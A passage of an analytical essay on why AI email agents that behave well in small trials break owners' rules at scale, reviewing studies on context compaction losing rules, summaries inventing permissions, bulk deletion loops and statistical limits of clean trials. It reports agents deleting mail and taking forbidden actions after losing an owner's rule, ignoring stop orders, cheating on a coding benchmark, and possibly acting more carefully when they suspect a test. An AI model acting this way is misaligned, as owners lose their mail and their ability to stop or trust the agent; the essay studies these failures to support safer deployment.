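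Part of that rise is probably due to the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the fewest rules, about half a rule per summary. It also compacted least often, so the later points on the curve come mostly from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 of the three rules on average, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. These differences between models are larger than any an owner could achieve by rewording the rule.

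Repeated compaction does seem to lose information, though. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had an agent read a long document containing twelve facts and summarise its notes as it went. At the end, the agent could recall between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it had summarised most often. An agent that could look up the original text recalled about 95%. A test with a single question and answer could not distinguish the two designs. Tirmazi and colleagues note that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users after a compaction that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

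### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that losing a rule leads agents to break it, rather than a long, confusing session causing both the loss and the misbehavior. Each episode opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with ordinary work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program then checks the agent's tool call, so no judge has to interpret what happened.

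Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, three times each. While the rule was still in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates after compaction ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 to 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

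The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. These figures pool ordinary episodes with some in which planted text interfered with the summary, but the rates were nearly the same, 0% and 40%, in a smaller set of ordinary episodes.

Chen then edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in its context, even when the context was an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When the summary omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. Violations returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Nothing else changed, so the missing rule must have caused these violations. The test covered only one model and fairly short histories, but it isolates the cause better than any other experiment here.

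GLM-5.1's good record also depended on its own summaries. It broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from a summary it had written and in 53% when DeepSeek's model had written the summary. The acting model mattered too, contrary to Chen's conclusion that only the summarising model drives the failure. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek's own model broke the rule in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 33%.

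The type of rule also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that an organisation had chosen for itself, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Because of their training, models follow many of these norms even when no one has stated them. Their training doesn't give the same protection to an instruction like "Don't act until I tell you to", because deleting old newsletters is a normal thing for an email agent to do.

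As one would expect, the effect of compaction depended on where the rule was stored. A rule in the system message was not lost. When the same rule came as a user's instruction, violations rose by 50 points after compaction, and when it came as a memory entry, they rose by 45.

Chen's 30% is probably towards the high end for histories of this size, because the main runs allowed only very short summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of episodes. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke the rules in 28% of episodes.

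### How often a lost rule leads to harm

Salle and colleagues studied the same question in longer, more realistic work and found much less dramatic results. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. In the ProgramBench row, each case is one rule tracked from one compaction to the next. The row for real coding sessions counts only constraints that became relevant again.

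| Setting | Rule missing from the summary | Broken when missing | Broken when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox job | 75 of 100 | 28 of 75 (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Chen's ordinary episodes | 63 of 81 | 40% | 0 of 18 |
| ProgramBench | 3,940 of 4,980 | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions | 24 of 161 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

In the three laboratory settings, summaries lost the rule at almost the same rate, between 75% and 79%. What followed was completely different. The chance of a violation can be written as

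P(violation) = P(lost) × P(broken | lost) + P(kept) × P(broken | kept),

and nearly all the variation lies in P(broken | lost). Chen's episodes all end with a request to break the rule. An inbox offers the agent something to delete every few emails. An agent rebuilding a program may go for hours without any reason to use the internet. A lost rule is therefore most dangerous in jobs that keep presenting the forbidden action as the obvious next step, and clearing out an inbox is one of them.

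Salle and colleagues found that agents in both settings broke dropped rules more often than kept ones, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28), and the researchers don't claim that dropping a rule causes violations. Their data also suggest that compaction doesn't explain every violation. In ten of the 12 ProgramBench runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it began before the first compaction. In 26 of the 33 violations in the real coding sessions, the agent broke a constraint that the summary had kept.

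These results are compatible with Chen's. The edited summaries show that removing a rule can cause violations, but such removals can still account for only a small share of the violations in ordinary coding work.

### Why good task scores can hide the loss

Salle and colleagues also varied the point at which the harness compacted, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Scores hardly changed for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about one million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window, and its score on one benchmark, which involves reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting.

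Compaction can do harm even when the score stays flat, because the score measures the finished product, which an agent can complete from its own files without the lost rules. A program built by cheating can pass the same tests as one built within the rules, and may well pass more.

The researchers rescored their runs, giving a zero to any run in which the agent broke a rule. The original scores stayed flat as compactions accumulated, but the new scores fell to 0.28 below the task average for runs with 32 or more compactions. This only suggests that compaction leads to rule-breaking, because runs with many compactions are also longer and give the agent more time to cheat.

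When asked about a fact it has lost, an agent can often tell that the fact is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Claude model compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts into a short summary and then answered questions about 20 of them. It got eight right and reported that the information for the other twelve was gone. But nothing in an inbox job prompts the agent to ask whether it was supposed to wait, so it has no occasion to notice that the instruction is missing.

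### Summaries that add permission

Summaries can also contain permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared summaries written by small open-weight models with an exact record of what each task allowed. False approvals were rare, appearing in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. Some of these summaries left out that a manager had withdrawn an approval, while others turned permission to delete one record into a broader permission.

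False approvals were rare, but agents sometimes acted on them. Chu restarted agents from summaries containing a false approval, and they took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. The number fell to 7 when neutral filler replaced the false sentences, and to zero when agents had the full history instead of a summary. Chu chose to pool these runs after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

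Another of Chu's tests may explain why repeating the rule in the inbox job helped only partly. Chu planted a false approval in the summaries, and agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding a correct statement of the permissions reduced this only to 42, while removing the false sentence reduced it to 1. In the inbox session that *Lost in Context Compaction* describes in detail, the summary omitted the rule and also changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so a reminder to wait conflicts with the task as the summary states it.

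Agents rely heavily on such entries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary when it took that action. A summary that merged Yue's two jobs into one clean-up would have contained such an entry.

### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy, asking for better summaries, isn't enough. *Lost in Context Compaction* added an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint, which raised retention on the chats from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

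Storing the rules separately from the summary worked much better. The researchers had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness then attached to the end of every summary. Retention rose to 90–95% across the three kinds of history, and compliance on two-choice questions rose from about 54% to 93–96%. A model that had never seen the rule got about half of these questions right, so the rule had almost no effect when compliance was 54%. Maintaining the list takes at most 13 seconds of processing per 100,000 tokens.

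The list might still have missed Yue's instruction. It retained 88% of rules about actions, its lowest rate for any kind of rule. The small model is also told to ignore anything that applies only to the current task, and it could easily mistake "don't action until I tell you to" for that kind of instruction. The researchers didn't try the list on the inbox job. They also describe no way to remove a rule from the list, though a rule like Yue's is supposed to end when the owner gives approval.

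Chen tested a similar remedy, reinserting the rule word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models, even when the rule was among 15 irrelevant ones. Agents didn't become overcautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. But Chen's harness was set up in advance with the sentence to reinsert, whereas with a real owner, something first has to pick the rule out of the conversation.

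*Ghost in the Context* (2026) adds that if the rules no longer fit in the available space, the harness should stop rather than shorten them silently.

None of these remedies guarantees compliance. When *Lost in Context Compaction* gave agents working tools and put the rule directly after the summary, the agents followed it in 99.7% of the cases that could be judged. The rule was also repeated to the inbox agents, but they still deleted mail in 13% of sessions. The main difference may be the number of decisions. Agents in the tool test made one, while the inbox agents kept working until the context filled again. If each decision had an independent 0.3% chance of going wrong, 46 decisions would produce a 13% failure rate.

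### What the experiments leave open

No one has run the original OpenClaw setup. The inbox job used OpenClaw's summarising prompt but replaced the whole history with the summary, whereas OpenClaw keeps recent messages as they are. Keeping them probably wouldn't have saved a rule from the start of a long session, though it might have saved one typed shortly before compaction. The experiment also left out OpenClaw's note-saving turn. Chen's work comes closest to testing real products. It used components from existing agent frameworks, and DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 35% to 100% of 20 runs, depending on the component, so the problem is not limited to harnesses built for research.

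The user in the inbox job was a script. A real owner would have read the suggestions and replied to them, and could have repeated the rule or noticed that the agent had started deleting. The script only said "Keep going", which pushed the agent to act without reminding it of the rule. The 30% figure is therefore a better guide to unattended runs than to supervised ones.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The inbox result comes from one open-weight model from 2025, and the most capable agents in any of these studies were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither of which is current. Newer models may write better summaries. The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much better one model can do than another, but two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend. An owner can't assume that a more capable agent keeps rules better, or that the rates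 measured here apply to their own agent.

The inbox experiment also has no comparison run without compaction. Agents deleted mail only after compaction, but by then they had also been working for longer and had reached a different part of the inbox. The difference between summaries with and without the rule suggests that the rule matters, but it doesn't show how many of the 30 sessions would have gone wrong anyway. Finding out would take a model with a context window large enough to hold all 157,000 tokens, so that it could finish the same inbox without compacting.

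## Experiments on other effects of larger tasks

By the time the inbox agents started deleting mail, they had read 100,000 tokens of email and dealt with nearly 300 messages. Compaction was only one of the changes since the start. The other changes would still occur with a context window large enough to avoid compaction, so a larger window removes only one of the differences between a large job and a small one.

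### Obeying a rule that is still in the context

A rule given at the start of a session can lose influence over a model even while it remains in the model's context. At each step, the model gives more weight to some parts of its context than to others, and everything added after the rule can reduce the weight the rule receives.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, looked for this effect in 4,416 trials across 12 models. Each model worked through a scripted debugging job. At the second turn, it read a file with eight rules for writing its replies. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules. The contexts never went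 far beyond 35,000 tokens.

Gamage logged each rule separately for four of the models. These are the percentages of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
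| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral's model included the incident number in all of these reports. Gamage concludes that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep meeting requirements, possibly because meeting a requirement leaves an example in the model's history for it to copy, while obeying a prohibition does not. "Don't act until I tell you to" is a prohibition, so an owner might not notice when an agent stops obeying it if the agent still lays out its reports as asked.

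The data support a narrower claim, because most of the prohibitions held. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or better, and Qwen's compliance with its other four stayed at 90% or better. Models sometimes failed to meet requirements too. Qwen left the required closing tag off more than half of its reports at every depth. Most people would use bullet points in an incident report anyway, and once a model has used them, its own earlier replies encourage more. The 12 models also didn't follow a common pattern. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even the shortest, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 16% of trials at turn 5 and 27% at turn 25.

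The effect of extra tools in the same experiment may matter more to owners. In some trials, Gamage connected 20 extra cloud-computing tools, whose descriptions added about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, this raised the share of trials with a broken rule from 27% to 63% for Mistral's model and from 3% to 23% for Llama 3.3. Neutral tool descriptions of similar length accounted for none of the overall effect in Llama and 38% of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the subject matter of the tools had more effect than the length of their descriptions. By turn 25, the gap had mostly closed. Still, an owner who connects a calendar, a file store and a chat account on the day of the handover is changing the agent's tools as well as the number of emails.

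A reasonable trial could expose this kind of weakening. With the extra tools connected, Mistral's model fell below 50% on the bullet rule at around 15,000 tokens, which is 30 emails at 500 tokens each, and a test inbox of 40 such emails would exceed that length.

Some agents stop working properly when their context gets longer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required tools, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, although the results section describes only a halving. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

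These results measure refusals of harmful requests that the models learned in training, not obedience, since no owner had given them a rule. Fewer refusals also didn't mean more harm, because Grok 4 Fast's score on the harmless tasks had fallen to zero by 200,000 tokens, and an agent in that state can't do much, harmful or not.

The position of the padding is more relevant to an inbox. Padding did more damage after the task description than before it, and an inbox job also puts the owner's instruction first, followed by thousands of emails. In GPT-4.1-nano, however, ordinary prose did less damage than the random tokens used for the headline figures, so email would probably do less damage too.

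In Chen's check, by contrast, GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a 5,900-token context. That is about a dozen emails, far too short to show whether the result would hold for an inbox of thousands. But length can't fully explain why Chen and Gamage got such different results, because Mistral's model was already breaking the bullet rule in 27% of reports at turn 5, when the context held only about 2,600 tokens. The kind of rule probably matters more. Chen's agents faced one conspicuous decision, such as whether to send a forbidden email, whereas a model writing a long report can break a rule on any line.

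The inbox experiment has better evidence on this point than either. In 20 runs of 100,000 tokens each, no agent broke the rule while it was still visible. Twenty runs of one model is a small sample, since an agent that broke the rule in one run out of ten would still have a one-in-eight chance of following it in all 20. Even so, agents seem to follow a visible rule against acting much more reliably in a long context than a visible rule about formatting.

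### Errors over many steps

An agent can follow every instruction and still make more mistakes as the job goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a long task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number in a list in its context and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

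If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error spoils the job, then the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a 693-step task. The two would be hard to tell apart in a ten-step trial.

The models did worse than this formula predicts because p fell as the job went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, because a language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, including patterns of mistakes.

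This effect was largely absent in models that reason in writing before they answer. For the reasoning versions of Qwen3, making every earlier answer wrong did not lower accuracy at turn 100. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum in one go, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models are all from 2025, and their successors are much stronger.

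An error in a running total makes the next total wrong too, but a wrongly archived receipt doesn't by itself corrupt the decision about the next email. It does stay in the context as a precedent, so an agent that has filed one invoice as junk may treat the next one the same way. Reasoning should help here too, but it's hard to say how much because, unlike a sum, the question of whether an email is worth keeping often has no right answer.

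### Time horizons and reliability

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the time horizon. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent can run.

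The horizon of the best public models rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to more than 14 hours in February 2026. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure.

But a 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and the horizon for more reliable success is much shorter. In February 2026 the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, about 14 times shorter. An owner who hands over a real inbox presumably wants a success rate above 99%, but METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

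Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So failure often depends more on the task than on luck, and repeating a trial task that the agent can do won't reveal which other tasks it will fail.

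Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them about 30, but it climbed after that. Someone who sees an agent move comfortably from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks might expect the next tenfold increase, to five-hour tasks, to be just as easy, when it is much harder.

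METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Sorting 5,000 emails is likewise a very short task done 5,000 times, rather than a long task. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can understand the job, but poor evidence of how many emails it will get wrong.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the estimated rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

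Measurements of real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform for the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

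Naam uses this gap to argue against forecasts of rapid progress, but it doesn't necessarily mean that METR measured anything badly. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier ones. A toy inbox is similarly tidy. The owner knows what every message is and which ones should go, and nothing in it depends on outside context, such as a phone call months earlier.

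### Acting on hundreds of emails at once

An agent can read 40 test messages and decide about each. With 5,000, it has a good reason to write a short program that selects messages by some criterion and processes them in a loop. Yue's agent wrote commands like this, including its "nuclear option". If it had judged the toy messages one by one, the weeks of trial had tested its judgement of individual emails but not the date filter it used on the real inbox.

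A loop makes different mistakes from a model working by hand. It treats the last message exactly as it treated the first, which is why Sinha and colleagues mention programs as a way around errors in long execution. But if the criterion is wrong, the loop repeats the error on every message that matches.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If it handles 5,000 emails one at a time, it will mishandle about 50, scattered through the job, and an attentive owner may catch the first few. If it instead makes a single decision about a filter that covers the whole inbox, it has a 99% chance of mishandling no emails and a 1% chance of mishandling them all. The average loss is the same, but the owner can learn very little about the second case from a few clean trials.

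Speed then determines how much is lost before anyone can react. A loop that deletes one message a second deletes 180 in three minutes, roughly the time between Yue's first question and her last order to stop. It would empty a 40-message inbox before the owner had read the notification. Telling the agent to stop in the chat may also fail, as Yue found.

The incidents involving Yue and Guillemot make this danger hard to dismiss, but two incidents aren't enough to show how often agents choose a loop or how large a job has to be before they do. An easy test would be to give one agent inboxes of 40, 400 and 4,000 messages, with the same rule and a context window large enough for all of them, and record when it stops handling messages individually.

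### Accounts that look like a test

Email accounts made up for a trial tend to look artificial. All the messages may date from the same afternoon, the senders have invented names, and there are no ongoing conversations. Models' training data includes a lot about how people test AI, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, a trial without mistakes overstates how careful it will be with real mail. The bias could also run the other way if the agent treats fake mail as harmless to delete.

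An agent can tell that it is being tested more easily in a home trial than in a laboratory one. Its owner may tell it that the inbox is a toy, or connect an account with "test" in its name.

Recognition of this kind is a poor explanation for the inbox experiment. A model might well recognise the Enron emails, which are famous, but the agents deleted mail only after compaction, and the emails after it looked no more real than the ones before. Recognition is harder to rule out in Yue's case, where the inbox changed in both appearance and size. Separating the two effects would require running the same job on identical mail and telling the agent in half of the runs that the account is real.

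### Which effects larger windows and newer models reduce

The evidence is strongest for errors over many steps. It covers more than a dozen models, and Sinha and colleagues changed the history directly instead of just observing long runs. Newer models have also reduced this effect more than the others, through reasoning and better accuracy at each step, but a larger context window does little to reduce it.

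Some models, but not all, become less likely to obey a rule as the context grows. The experiments that show this most clearly used formatting rules or random padding, and they tested models that are now old. Newer models may well be better, but a larger context window could make the problem worse, because more text can accumulate after the rule before anything clears it. Salle and colleagues found that later compaction made no difference to the scores of models with million-token windows, but they let the context fill to at most 38% of the window, so their result doesn't cover fuller contexts.

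The mechanism behind bulk action is almost certainly real, but its frequency is unknown. A larger context window does not prevent it, and a model that writes better code may use a loop sooner. I would still put it above the other effects on an owner's list of concerns, because one bad decision can empty an entire inbox.

Of the explanations for failures like Yue's, test recognition has the weakest evidence. A larger context window wouldn't reduce it, and a more capable model is probably better at spotting a fake account.

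## What a successful small trial can and cannot prove

Twenty clean sessions on a test inbox are strong evidence that an agent is safe only if an unreliable agent would rarely get through that many without a failure.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in a single session. If sessions are independent and p stays the same, the agent gets through n of them cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5%:

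p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 20 trial sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. An agent that fails in one session out of eight would still get through 20 sessions without a failure about 7% of the time, so the trial can't rule out a failure rate that high.

For longer trials, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. An owner needs about 300 sessions without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%.

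*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound, which is a cautious limit, as an estimate can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an owner's old agent is known to fail in 5% of sessions, and a new one has had 20 sessions without a failure. The new agent looks much worse if the owner compares its bound of 13.9% with the old agent's rate. But if the owner began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the average estimate for the new agent is 1/22, or 4.5%, which is slightly better than the old one. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 2.4%. The paper recommends using what one already knows instead of assuming ignorance. For an email agent, that includes other people's experiments. Someone who has read that agents deleted mail in 30% of sessions after compaction has no reason to start from ignorance about their own agent.

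### The effect of quantity alone

Even if an agent handles each message as reliably in the real inbox as in the trial, it is much more likely to make at least one mistake because there are more messages, just as it would be in a task with more steps. If it gets each message wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Error rate | 50 messages | 500 messages | 5,000 messages |
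|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

If an agent makes one error per thousand messages, 19 out of 20 inbox owners would see no errors in a 50-message trial, but nearly all of them would then see at least one error in the real inbox.

A clean run can also be turned into a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

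t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has worked perfectly for any period, it has an even chance of working perfectly for that long again. By the same rule, an agent that has handled 50 messages without error has an even chance of handling 50 more without error, and about a 1% chance of handling 5,000 more. To be 95% confident that it will handle an inbox of 5,000 messages without error, the owner would first need to see it handle 95,000, or 19 such inboxes.

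These forecasts are probably too pessimistic for a good agent, because they assume less prior knowledge than people have. Most owners could tolerate five misfiled newsletters. But for an owner who can't accept a single wrong deletion, no realistic trial is long enough, and it makes more sense to ensure that deletions can be undone.

### When sessions or errors go together

All of these calculations assume independence, which home trials often lack. An owner might make up four test inboxes and run each five times. If the five runs on an inbox always end the same way, the trial contains four observations, and the bound rises from 13.9% to 52.7%. For partial correlation, statisticians use an effective sample size,

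n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in a group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 20 sessions are worth about seven, and the bound is roughly 36%.

The same correction applies to the inbox experiment, in which five sessions shared each summary, and to jobs that owners repeat because they went well. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a tenth success on a familiar task adds very little evidence.

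A filter that covers the whole inbox is the extreme case of correlated errors, but milder correlation also changes the kind of risk. Suppose the agent judges mail by sender, and the 5,000 messages come from 100 senders with 50 messages each. At the same average error rate of one in a thousand, the chance that anything goes wrong is 9.5%, compared with 99.3% if errors were independent. But each misjudged sender affects 50 messages, so the expected number of mishandled messages is five in both cases. An owner who looks only at how often jobs go wrong will think the agent that judges by sender is far safer, but one who fears losing a whole correspondence may prefer the agent with independent errors.

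### A condition that never arises in the trial

Let C be the event that compaction occurs during a session, p₁ the failure rate when it does, and p₀ the failure rate when it doesn't. The overall failure rate is then

P(failure) = P(C) × p₁ + (1 − P(C)) × p₀.

In a trial on a small inbox, P(C) is zero, so the first term disappears and the trial measures only p₀. Twenty clean sessions show that p₀ is probably below 13.9%, and 10,000 would show that it is probably below 0.03%. With either result, p₁ could still be anywhere from zero to 100%. In the real inbox, P(C) is close to one, so the failure rate depends almost entirely on p₁.

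An owner can easily confuse this problem with having too few sessions. More sessions reduce the uncertainty about p₀, which is why a long trial makes people more confident. Yue may have learned very accurately how the agent behaves in small inboxes from her weeks with the toy inbox.

If compaction happens only occasionally during the trial, the trial provides very little information about p₁. Suppose one session in 20 compacts, p₁ is 30%, and p₀ is zero. The agent then fails in 1.5% of sessions, and a 20-session trial has a 74% chance of showing no failures. A trial would need 199 sessions to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

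If p₁ is 30%, nine full-size sessions would very likely reveal the problem, since the chance that all nine are clean is 0.7⁹, or 4%. The owner could run them on a copy of the inbox, where deletions do no harm. That is a far better use of time than months with a toy account, but nine sessions are enough only because 30% is a high rate. If p₁ were 5%, nine sessions would reveal the problem only 37% of the time, and nine clean ones would leave an upper bound of 28% on p₁. Bringing that bound below 1% would take 299 clean full-size sessions, which is too many for most owners but feasible for a company that can run copies of an inbox overnight.

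C can stand for any condition missing from the trial, such as a hostile email or permission to delete. An owner can't list every such condition, but can use the formula to examine a clean record by asking which conditions had zero probability during the trial.

### Reliability relative to a pattern of use

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, and John Musa of Bell Laboratories addressed it with the operational profile, a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" (Musa, 1993, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*). The profile specifies a program's inputs and how often each occurs (Musa and Ackerman, 1989, *Quantifying Software Validation*). Testers choose test cases in the same proportions, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until they have the confidence they want that the failure rate is low enough. The result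 applies only to that profile. If 2% of real mail is legal correspondence and the test inbox has none, the trial doesn't measure how reliably the agent would handle the real mail.

*Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large system at Bell Laboratories whose reliability in beta testing, where outside users try a product before its release, differed from what its developers had expected from earlier testing. The developers attributed the difference to the operational profile.

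For an agent, the profile has to describe sessions as well as messages. Even a perfectly representative sample of the real inbox might never trigger compaction if the owner feeds it to the agent 50 messages at a time in fresh sessions. Such a trial would not reproduce the real job, because context accumulates during a session. The 3,000th message in a long session is a different input from the same message at the start of a new one.

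Butler and Finelli's calculations in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), like the ones above, assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant. If it changes during a run, they wrote in a footnote, testers would have to put the system into a random state for each point in the run and then test it from there. For an inbox agent, that means starting some tests from the kind of context it would have after thousands of messages, including a summary written by its own model. *Lost in Context Compaction* did something close to this with its saved summaries.

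Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. Engineers can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry in use and infer that it will hold under lighter traffic. That inference works only if they know the stress factor and the structure responds to it smoothly, and software usually meets neither condition.

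An agent's context is a partial exception, because the number of tokens in its history is a measurable stress factor. The agent's behavior can change abruptly at compaction, but an owner who knows the compaction threshold can test beyond it, which the engineers of 1993 often could not do.

### How much testing can establish

Both 1993 papers were about aircraft and nuclear plants, where the required failure rates are extremely low. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed chance of failure was one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate.

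Few owners need such high reliability from an email agent, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testing can establish more modest levels. Two of the papers' other warnings apply more directly to email agents.

After a fix, the tester has a new program, and the fix may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. An owner who rewrites the agent's instructions or switches to a newer model is in the same position. The earlier clean sessions are still some evidence, since much of the setup is unchanged, but they no longer support the bound calculated from them.

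The other concerns safeguards that appear to back each other up. Butler and Finelli described programs written by separate teams to do the same job, with a vote to settle disagreements. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see one. That result would seem to confirm their assumption of independence. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

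An owner might ask a second agent to approve each deletion. If each agent wrongly approves one deletion in 100, and their errors are independent, the pair should let through one in 10,000. But if both work from the same summary, and it omits the rule that forbids a deletion, both may approve that deletion. The true rate could then be close to one in 100, and a small trial in which neither agent sees a summary would not reveal that their errors are linked.

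### Why pilot programmes shrink at scale

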